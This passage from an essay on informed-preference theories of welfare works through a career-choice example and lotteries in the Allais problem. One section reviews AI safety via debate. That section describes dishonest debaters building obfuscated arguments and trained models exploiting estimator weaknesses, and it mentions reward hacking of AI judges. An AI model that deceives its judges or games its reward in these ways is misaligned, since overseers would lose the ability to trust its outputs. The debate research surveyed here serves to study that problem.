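Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can be presented in many ways, and that what a person wants may depend on the presentation. Ana could learn what nurses earn from a monthly figure, a percentage of her present salary, or a list of what she would have to give up, and she could learn about night shifts from a table of hours or a film. These presentations are all accurate, but they may leave her with different desires. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid presentation, but that doesn't determine which one to use, because a film about a grateful patient can be just as vivid as a film about an exhausted nurse.

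If we showed Ana all of the films, the order could affect her conclusion, because a film is hard to forget once she has seen it. Choosing a balanced selection would require someone to decide how much weight to give the grateful patient and the exhausted nurse, which is close to the question Ana was trying to answer.

Yudkowsky takes a more modest approach to a similar problem. He imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could explain what a circular preference is and ask him what he would like us to do about his. If his answer varies wildly with the wording of the explanation, Yudkowsky suggests falling back on something simpler, such as giving him whichever topping he would pick from all three, or letting him choose for himself. An analyst could do the same for Ana. If two fair descriptions of a nurse's pay lead her to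 opposite conclusions, her preference is unsettled, and the analyst should not choose between the descriptions on her behalf.

### Too many lives for one mind

To know what every option would be like, a person might have to live through them all, and some experiences exclude others. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what another would have been like as her first. Sobel, Connie Rosati, Velleman and Don Loeb each argued that no idealised person could have an accurate picture of every life open to her.

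Sobel considered a way round this in 1994, which crazy88 summarises. The idealised person lives each life in turn and loses her memory after each one, so that it doesn't affect how she experiences the next. At the end, all the memories come back. Sobel doubted that this would work. Suddenly remembering a life along with hundreds of others is quite unlike living it, so she might not be able to judge what it was worth to the person living it. The process might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but someone who could do so may be too unlike the original person to set the standard for that person.

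Railton's idealised person only advises the actual one, but Sobel thought that even an adviser might be biased. The idealised person has known a far better existence, so he might think his actual self would be better off dead. Similarly, someone whose mind was damaged in an accident might judge his life unbearable, mainly because he compared it with what he had before.

Sobel also pointed out that people's outlooks change over time. An idealised Ana of thirty and an idealised Ana of sixty may give conflicting advice, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them. crazy88 replies with a model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which many versions of Ana are extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of them form a parliament that votes and trades. No version has to live more than one life, so none of them needs amnesia. A commenter on the post went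 further, arguing that there can't be too many voices because the only limit is how many we can model.

Members of the parliament may still misjudge what each other's lives are worth, because they haven't experienced them. If most of the lives open to Ana would drive her mad, a random selection of members would produce what crazy88 calls "a vote by the mad". The bargaining rules can also cause problems. In a 2023 note added to his article, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of parliaments of different people in which a failure to agree would put a random member in charge. Suppose 1% of the members want to make everyone else miserable, and misery is a hundred times as bad as the best outcome is good. The others would concede almost anything to avoid a 1% chance of a hostile member taking over. A parliament of Anas could have the same weakness if a few of them were bitter enough.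 Someone must therefore choose the members and the bargaining rules, and these choices are also exclusion conditions.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, avoids the superhuman adviser. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and considered judgment about their options. He thinks the standard criticisms cast doubt on theories that use ideal preferences but not on those that use informed ones.

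Critics such as Sugden reply that even informed preferences require an "inner rational agent" in each person, and that there is no reason to think such an agent exists. If the preferences are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with the person's welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that a self with a radically different brain is a different individual and cannot judge what is good for the original person. Fumagalli answers that we can check whether a preference is well informed and reasonably consistent without assuming anything about hidden agents. Such preferences are also connected to welfare, because people who act on bad information tend to fail to achieve their goals, and people with cyclic preferences can accept a series of trades that is sure to leave them worse off.

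This is a good answer to the worry about impossible minds, because Ana can read the current salary table and spend a week on a ward without becoming a different person. But Fumagalli also accepts that the amount of information needed may vary with the person and the choice. Someone therefore has to decide when Ana knows enough, and that decision determines the result if she would choose to retrain after one week on the ward but to stay in her job after four.

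### Idealised selves who disagree

Ana's possible selves might still disagree after they have all learned the same things. Suppose one Ana spends her first month on hospital wards and then studies pensions, while another studies pensions first. The first may come to see pensions as a distraction from what matters, and the second may see the wards as a place where people neglect their own future. Each thinks her own path taught her to see clearly. If desires are what make things good for a person, no further fact shows which Ana is right. They may come to agree after more reflection, but this isn't guaranteed.

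A considered set can handle this kind of disagreement with the same permissive rule it uses for several fixed points. Staying and retraining both belong to the set if each is recommended by some acceptable idealised Ana. The rule makes the set larger, but nobody has to choose between the two idealised Anas or give them votes. It also handles Sobel's point about outlooks that change over time and Velleman's about presentations, since both are objections to the idea that idealisation gives a single answer.

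Other objections apply to a set as much as to a single answer. If there is no reason to idealise desires, as Enoch argues, there is no reason to collect many idealised verdicts either. If no mind could hold the necessary experiences, as Rosati and Sobel argue, the fully informed Anas do not exist, so the set of their recommendations is empty. A set also does not correct errors that all the idealised selves share. If each of them has grown used to a better life and underrates an ordinary one, every recommendation will be biased.

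The permissive rule can make manipulation a bigger problem, because it admits the sabbatical if even one acceptable version of Ana heard the travel agent's story and remained swayed by it. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay suggests, as a partial safeguard, giving less weight to an extrapolated self the harder it would be to explain her wishes to the present person, and discounting recommendations much more than warnings. If a far wiser Ana gave advice for reasons the present Ana couldn't follow, a warning against retraining would still be a reason to hesitate, but the present Ana could reasonably ignore a recommendation to take up some strange new life.

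Yudkowsky sets an even stricter limit when one person extrapolates another's wishes. He thinks a helpful friend should not go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because we are bad at predicting each other and too fond of interfering. If she says that she has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept her answer. An analyst who followed this advice would explain to Ana how the agent's story had influenced her and ask whether she wanted it to count. Her answer could be mistaken, and it might depend on how well the analyst explained the influence, but she would have heard his objections to the story before answering.

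## Long exchanges of replies, and debate between AI systems

The travel agent might answer the analyst's objections, the analyst might reply, and Ana might change her mind each time. Cailloux's definition tests an argument against only one further argument, so it would miss anything later in the exchange.

### Adding a step

Let $W(x; a, b, \dots)$ mean that Ana favours option $x$ after hearing the arguments $a, b, \dots$ in that order. Suppose a supporter of $x$ and an opponent take turns presenting arguments. The supporter goes first, and either may pass. Each turn adds a quantifier to the condition $x$ must meet.

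| Steps | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\exists a\; W(x; a)$ | some argument convinces her |
| 2 | $\exists a\, \forall b\; W(x; a, b)$ | some argument convinces her whatever the objection |
| 3 | $\exists a\, \forall b\, \exists c\; W(x; a, b, c)$ | there is an argument for which every objection has an answer |
| 4 | $\exists a\, \forall b\, \exists c\, \forall d\; W(x; a, b, c, d)$ | as for 3, and the answer survives every further objection |

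The quantifiers alternate because the supporter needs only one good move at each turn but must have a reply to every move the opponent could make. Their order matters here too, because if $\exists c$ came before $\forall b$, the same answer would have to work against every objection.

An option can survive at one depth and fall at the next. Suppose these are the only things anyone can say about retraining, and each point wins Ana over from the one it answers:

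- Supporter: retraining would mean more to her than her present job.
  - Opponent: she always tires of new enthusiasms.
    - Supporter: she has played the cello for twenty years.
  - Opponent: she can't afford the course.
    - Supporter: a grant would cover the fees.
      - Opponent: the grant is only for people under thirty.

With one step, the case for retraining succeeds. With two it fails, because either objection defeats it. With three it succeeds again, because each objection has an answer. With four it fails, because the opponent can raise the cost of the course and then the age limit on the grant. Longer exchanges give the same result, because nobody can answer the point about the age limit. Dung's grounded extension, which sets no limit on the number of replies, also excludes the argument from meaning.

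If every line of argument ends, the verdict stops changing once the exchange is longer than the longest line. But someone who always agrees with the latest speaker never reaches a stable verdict as long as both sides keep replying. For them, an option survives an exchange only if its supporter speaks last.

The supporter could instead put all the answers into the opening argument, as the longer weather argument did by including a reply to the objection. Two steps would then be enough, but the opening would have to answer everything an opponent might say. If every statement has ten possible replies, a single opening leads to 100,000 exchanges of six statements. In a live exchange, the two sides go through only one of them.

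### Two systems and a judge

This saving is the main attraction of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. Unlike the advisers in Chung and Duggan's debate game, the systems have no favourite outcome and may even defend the same answer.

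In their example, the debate is about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may change his mind at every step, so the debate should continue, even if he already feels sure, until one side sees no way of changing his mind again and gives up. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

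If the judge's verdict on question $q$ is $H(q, x_0, x_1, \dots)$, the first speaker can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots).$$

This is the same alternating formula as Ana's, with the judge in her place. The hope is that when both players are strong, the one line of argument they follow is good evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner can learn about two Go players from the final score of one game.

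Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much a weak judge could learn this way. They replace the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. By itself, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one system proposes solutions for it to check, it can solve those in NP. Each further turn extends the range, and if the number of turns may also grow polynomially, debate lets the judge solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

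Counting primes shows how a judge can check an answer that he could not work out himself. Alice claims that there are 168 primes below 1,000, of which 95 are below 500. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, Alice splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check her additions and test whether that number is prime.

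The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also lets us design a judge to suit the problem, whereas Ana has to judge her own career. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy. In their only reported experiment, the judge was a program that was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won for 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits.

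They also expect that some questions would take too long to settle. Alice may then argue that nobody could resolve the question in, say, a hundred steps, and Bob can refute her by resolving it within that limit. If the judge's opinion still swings with the last few statements, the method isn't working. Researchers can check for this by asking him his opinion as the debate goes on, and an analyst could ask Ana in the same way.

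### Errors that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power face a problem that the theorem does not cover. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

The simplest illustration involves a very large number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to attack. If he guesses, his opponent divides that claim into two more, and he has to guess again.

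The judge can't simply side with the debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a liar can say this about any long, correct proof. Barnes and Christiano think judges could learn to recognise the trick in the factoring example, but they found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. They conclude that we can trust a long argument only if the debaters could find a flaw by checking steps at random, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

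Ana could face the same problem. Suppose someone's case for retraining depends on forty forecasts about the next twenty years. Ana is sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't identify the bad forecast. If replying "one of these is probably wrong" is enough to defeat the argument, the same reply will defeat most long arguments, including good ones. If it isn't enough, the argument may remain undefeated only because nobody can find the flaw.

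Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In the last round, the protocol compares his probability with a human judgment. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the amount depends on the size of the error.

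Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error among ten further subclaims, his estimate in the next round is off by about 1 point, so she gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that limit her gains in this way. When each claim has only a few subclaims, he doesn't need much more computation than Alice does.

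The drawback is that Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument, so an honest prover is sure of winning only if her argument is stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, someone would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, and $\rho$ is 4. If an argument needs forty forecasts to all be true, $\rho$ is 40. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of such arguments anyway. That seems right for the forty forecasts, but rejecting unstable arguments would be a serious loss in mathematics,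 where a proof often depends on every step.

The paper's original version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. Even the corrected theorem may give a weak training signal, since it guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of depth $d$. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, this is 1/4096.

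Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two language models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour, and did not learn to play truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. But each model had only about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so stronger models might do better.

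### Do judges get closer to the truth?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each spoke three times, in at most 100 words. Across five conditions, 507 human judges said which statement they believed, read a debate or questioned a single AI adviser, and then answered again.

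| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, and far more people corrected a mistake than gave up a true belief, which is encouraging. But their accuracy started below the 50% that guessing would give, and 53 correct answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The people who questioned one adviser became no more accurate, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

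Pooling opinions helped more. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and gave confident judges' votes more weight. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Some judges also discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate, but this barely changed their accuracy.

AI judges produced mixed results. Among models not instructed to hold a particular opinion, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models probably knew many of the facts already.

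Debate may also be useful in training even if it doesn't make every judge more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained by debate less often learn to get a good score from an AI judge without doing the task well. In one version of the instructions, the judge must decide whether a mathematical answer is correct and ignore persuasive language.

### When the question is what someone values

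These experiments all rely on an answer key. Carro and colleagues left out questions without one because a change of mind on them would not show that anyone's judgment had improved. If a debate gives Ana the wrong answer about whether she qualifies for the grant, she can find out by reading the rules, but she has no similar way to check an answer about whether pay matters more than meaning.

An earlier experiment used questions of the second kind. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They asked four language models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated these in front of a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

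Before some debates, models could choose which side to argue after reading a description of a judge likely to disagree with them. They often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely switched without a description. Someone using such a system to examine her own values might therefore hear the best case for what she already thinks.

The models won more often when they defended the answer they had first given. The researchers take this to support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared many of the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side about 85% of the time when different debaters argued the same question. A separate model, GPT-5, rated the arguments that models made against their own answers as clearer and more relevant, so the side that won more often did not obviously have the better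 arguments.

The choice of debaters may also affect which considerations come up. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compares AI-written debates with human ones on matching topics and finds that the AI debates appeal to a broad range of values but organise them differently. In its illustration, the human debate concentrates on a few related values, while the AI debate covers a wider range. That range might remind Ana of something she had forgotten, or it might draw her attention away from the two things she cares about most.

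The formal models don't remove the difficulty. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, assume a true scenario that determines what each debater can do. The side that is right will then usually have more and better arguments. Nothing guarantees that advantage when the dispute is over what Ana should care about. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), like the work on provers and estimators, treats human judgment as an oracle that returns a fixed yes or no to each question. If Ana is the oracle, the right answer to a large question about her values is whatever follows from her answers to small ones.

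On that approach, a well-played debate defines what Ana values rather than revealing a preference she already had. If retraining belongs to her considered set exactly when its supporter can win in front of her, perfect debaters can't reach the wrong result. We could still object to the definition, for example because her small answers depend on her mood or because a moving story won the debate. If we instead think Ana has a preference that exists apart from any debate, the debate could miss it, but we have no independent record of it to compare with the result.

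Some tests of debate don't require knowing the correct answer. Irving and colleagues propose testing whether longer debates reduce bias on questions where people's unaided answers are biased. If a judge treats two job applicants differently only because of their names, we know he is biased without knowing whom he should hire. This works because almost everyone agrees that the name is irrelevant, but there is no such agreement about how much weight Ana should give to pay.

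A debate about values also doesn't have to produce one winner. In the holiday example, Irving and colleagues let Alice argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that Alice can't answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds incomparable with it. If neither adviser can name such an advantage for staying or retraining, Ana has a reason to keep both in her considered set. It is still worth settling first whether she qualifies for the grant, because the answer may rule out retraining without any debate about what matters to her.

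## What people do when shown arguments against their choices

The formal accounts assume a lot about how people respond to arguments. For example, a decisive argument has to convince Ana on good days and bad days, and still convince her after she hears the next objection. Nobody seems to have tested this on anything like a choice of career. The closest experiments use lotteries, because economists have exact axioms for choosing between lotteries and know which questions lead people to break them. An experimenter can show someone the axiom he has broken and see whether he changes his mind.

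### The Allais choices

The best-known questions of this kind come from the French economist Maurice Allais. Suppose you draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and the number determines your prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

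You first choose between A and B, then between C and D. Many people choose A because it makes them rich for certain. They then choose D because they will probably win nothing either way, and D has the bigger prize.

This combination breaks the sure-thing principle, an axiom in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice. Under this principle, an event in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. A and B give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If you cover that column, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C. The independence axiom is similar but is stated in terms of probabilities. If one lottery is better than another, it should still be better after you mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

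Allais put questions like these to Savage in Paris in 1952. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Savage's choices broke his own axiom, and he then convinced himself that he had made an error. For him, the argument about the covered column outweighed the argument from certainty. Allais thought the original choices were perfectly reasonable.

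### Written arguments for and against the axiom

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people an Allais problem, showed them an argument for the choices they had not made, and let them choose again. Few changed their answers, and the most common pattern of choices still violated the independence axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but also describes two recent experiments that met modern standards and supported the original result.

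In the first of these, 147 people made choices for real money. Those who had followed the principle then read Allais's argument, and those who had broken it read Savage's.

| First choices | People | Argument they read | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| followed the principle | 87 | Allais's | 33 |
| broke the principle | 60 | Savage's | 32 |

The switches almost exactly cancelled out, so 61 people broke the principle after reading the arguments, compared with 60 before. But the violations were now more uniform. Of the 61 people, 50 chose as Allais would, and only 11 made the opposite pair of choices (B and C), for which nobody has offered a good argument. Savage's argument persuaded 32 people, half of whom had started with that opposite pair. Among those who had started with Allais's pair, 17 kept it and 16 switched to following the principle. Savage's argument therefore readily corrected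 choices that had no good argument behind them, but was only moderately effective against Allais's pair, which has one.

Other researchers asked people what they thought of the arguments. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) review this work in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments for and against the axiom before they chose. People rated the argument against the axiom as more compelling, yet in the Allais problem most of them chose as the axiom requires. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) had people rate 20 rules from zero to ten. Some rules were standard axioms, and others were common reasons for breaking the axioms. People typically rated the reasons for breaking the axioms higher, but their choices often contradicted their own rankings.

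These results matter for the choice between definitions. Cailloux and Meinard rely on what a person says about whether one argument trumps another, while Cailloux's later definition relies on what she chooses after hearing them. Someone who calls an argument compelling and then chooses against it could get different answers from the two definitions. (Finding an argument more compelling is weaker than thinking that it trumps the other, so the conflict may be less common than the ratings suggest.)

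Two more experiments gave the axioms somewhat more support. In 1968 MacCrimmon had business executives read arguments for and against several axioms, then discussed the axioms with them for about half an hour each. Most of their choices agreed with the axioms, either from the start or after the discussion, though later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered them. In 1974 Moskowitz gave people written arguments on both sides but no such discussion, and their choices moved only slightly towards the axiom.

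### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow. They then showed these people where their choices had broken those rules, without giving them any arguments.

Participants first saw six axioms, each as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each axiom, they could have a choice made according to the axiom or make it themselves. Then they answered 33 lottery questions, many of which were known to lead people to violate the axioms. Finally, they saw each conflict between an axiom they had picked and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

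On average, about 85% of participants picked each axiom. Picking one did not make them more likely to follow it. The table shows what they did about their violations, in percent.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way every time | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives: the best of three still wins when one of the others is gone | 78 | 2 | 19 |
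| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that two lotteries share changes nothing | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six axioms | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| Reversed axioms | 20 | 35 | 33 |

In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still left a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the person's own standards.

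The last row is a check on whether people will go along with any rule at all. Each axiom had a reversed version. Under reversed transitivity, for example, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should take C over A. Only about 10% of participants picked each of these rules, and those who did were more likely to drop the rule than to change their choices. They still changed their choices to fit an absurd rule in a fifth of cases, so some of the 47% for the real axioms may have had little to do with the axioms' merits.

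The check gave a worse result online, where Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people on the independence axiom alone. Three quarters picked the axiom and one quarter picked its reverse. But when people were shown that their choices broke a rule they had picked, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was the axiom or its reverse. People who did badly on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom, while people who did well were about equally likely to do either. If breaking the axiom were simply a failure to think, we would expect the careful reasoners to favour it more strongly.

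### Two versions of the same choice

Benjamin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people saw neither arguments nor axioms. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting equivalent choices in different forms. For example, one version might show two stages, each with a 50% chance, while another showed the final 25% chances. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could change either answer, both or neither. If a student preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the student could rank the options or decline to.

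The analysis focuses on the 237 students who repeated the exercise two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0% of the conflicts they were asked about. When asked about pairs of answers that already agreed, they changed only 1.9%, so the revisions were not just a reaction to being asked. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and circles from 38.1% to 5.3%.

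Students broke one axiom about as often at the end (14.2% of the time) as at the start (13.9%). The axiom requires that your plan for a later choice be the same whether or not you also have to make an earlier one, such as turning down a safe investment. Perhaps some students really do care about what they gave up to reach the later choice.

People can become more consistent just by reconsidering their choices. In an experiment by Breig and Feldman, described by Benjamin and colleagues, people made the same 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Nobody pointed out any conflict, yet an index of consistency with expected utility, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. Unless researchers compare people who see an argument with people who reconsider without one, they may therefore attribute to the argument changes that people would have made anyway.

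Students who revised a conflict also gave a reason. In 45.7% of cases they said their first choice was a mistake, and in 38.4% they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axiom. The second is more awkward for an analyst, because it suggests that the interview helped form the preference it was meant to find, and that different questions might have led to a different preference.

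### Whether the revisions last

The return visit gives the most direct evidence on this. In the first session, the average number of circles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1. When the students came back a few weeks later, it had risen to 0.8, so most of the improvement had disappeared. It then fell again to 0.2.

That overstates the problem with the revised choices, because most students faced different sums of money the second time, which gave them new chances to be inconsistent. A better test is whether the revised answers from the two sessions agree. Among students who faced the same sums both times, 72.5% of first answers matched across sessions, compared with 77.7% of final answers. Reconsidering made these students' answers more stable, but only by about five percentage points, and more than a fifth of their final answers still differed between sessions.

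### Why the results differ

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants sided with the axioms much more than Slovic and Tversky's did. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that this is because a simple rule looks attractive when shown on its own. Slovic and Tversky showed their participants a reason to break the axiom, such as the appeal of certainty, but Nielsen and Rehbeck did not. The reversed axioms don't substitute for such a reason, because nobody has a good reason to follow them.

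Herweg and colleagues changed the design to meet this criticism. They left out the reversed axioms and displayed lotteries in a way that made one reason for breaking an axiom visible, as in this example:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery dominates the second. Both give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. But someone who takes the first lottery may miss out on the €30 that the second pays in the last column, and might choose the second to avoid that regret. Participants also reviewed all their choices about an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it.

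Herweg and colleagues studied 237 participants and four axioms. They call a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the axiom, and intentional if she ended up doing neither. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional.

Much of the difference from Nielsen and Rehbeck's results comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had initially picked the axiom. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, for example from 73.2% to 43.4% for transitivity. About 70% of the intentional violations came from people who had not picked the axiom. Leaving these people out excludes those who most clearly reject the axiom. But including them can inflate the share of intentional violations, because a bored or confused person who changed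 nothing could count as an intentional violator, whereas a violation counted as a mistake only if the person went back and changed her choices.

Just over half of the participants violated dominance at least once, but when Herweg and colleagues showed 112 other people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, none did. Most clear-cut violations of the other three axioms were intentional under either display.

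In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found that people see violations as mistakes only for the irrelevant-alternatives and transitivity axioms. They suggest that the other axioms may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when it is pointed out. If so, a person who sticks to her choice has not necessarily rejected the argument against it.

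Participants may also try to please the experimenter, which researchers call a demand effect. Nielsen and Rehbeck hoped to weaken it by confronting people with rules they had picked themselves rather than an expert's advice. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their own wording ("In one question you chose … *but* in another") hinted at an error. Demand effects probably don't explain the results of the experiment with 147 people, since 53% of those who read Savage's argument were persuaded but only 36% of those who read Allais's were, and a wish to please should have made the two rates equal. In a related experiment, people who saw only the argument against their choices switched as often as people who saw both arguments.

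The designs also differ in how they treat someone who finds the sure-thing principle convincing but still wants A and D. Slovic and Tversky's first experiment recorded only people's new choices, so this person would look like someone who rejects the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people keep both the principle and the choices that conflict with it, and people did so in over a third of cases.

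### What the definitions can rely on

Cailloux and Meinard's definition can accommodate someone who keeps both, because it allows two incompatible claims to each have a decisive argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention a similar view among decision theorists, that a person may reasonably keep both a general rule and a choice that conflicts with it. But some of the participants who kept both were probably just tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, participants picked more rules and so had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last. If an analyst asks Ana about trumping at the end of a long interview, fatigue could affect her answer too.

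Cailloux and Meinard assume that a person's view of what an argument supports never changes. This assumption looks shakier, and they say they would extend the framework if practice showed a need. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants picked the dominance rule most often, yet they were least likely to change their choices to fit it. They may have accepted the rule but not seen, even after an explanation, that it applied to the lotteries in front of them. In that case the person is unsure what the argument supports, though nothing trumps it, so asking her about trumping would not reveal the problem.

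The stability that a decisive argument requires is the hardest condition to reconcile with the evidence. The Cornell students often gave different final answers a few weeks apart, although the experimenters had given them no new arguments in between. Changes with no visible cause are also hard to reconcile with answerability, the condition that whatever changes a person's mind must itself be open to a counterargument. Lotteries may exaggerate the problem, since people are often nearly indifferent between them and have no reason to remember what they decided. Ana's answers about her job may be more stable because she has thought about it for years.

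There is almost no evidence on how the order of arguments affects people's choices. The experimenters usually shuffled their questions to stop order from distorting the results, but none of them set out to compare people who had heard the same arguments in different orders. The judges in Carro and colleagues' AI debates gave their opinions only before and after a whole debate. None of these experiments followed an argument with an objection and then a reply to that objection, so closure under reinstatement is untested.

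The Allais choices would be well suited to filling these gaps. Half the participants could read Savage's argument and then Allais's, the other half could read them in reverse order, and everyone could choose again after each argument. Some could then read a reply to the second argument, or a single longer argument that included the reply, and everyone could come back a month later.

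## How an AI system could learn from a considered set

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from data about them instead of being given a fixed goal. To help Ana with her choice, a system that learns from a considered set would observe how she chooses and how she responds to arguments, estimate which options would survive her deliberation, and then decide what to do if more than one survives.

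### What choices reveal

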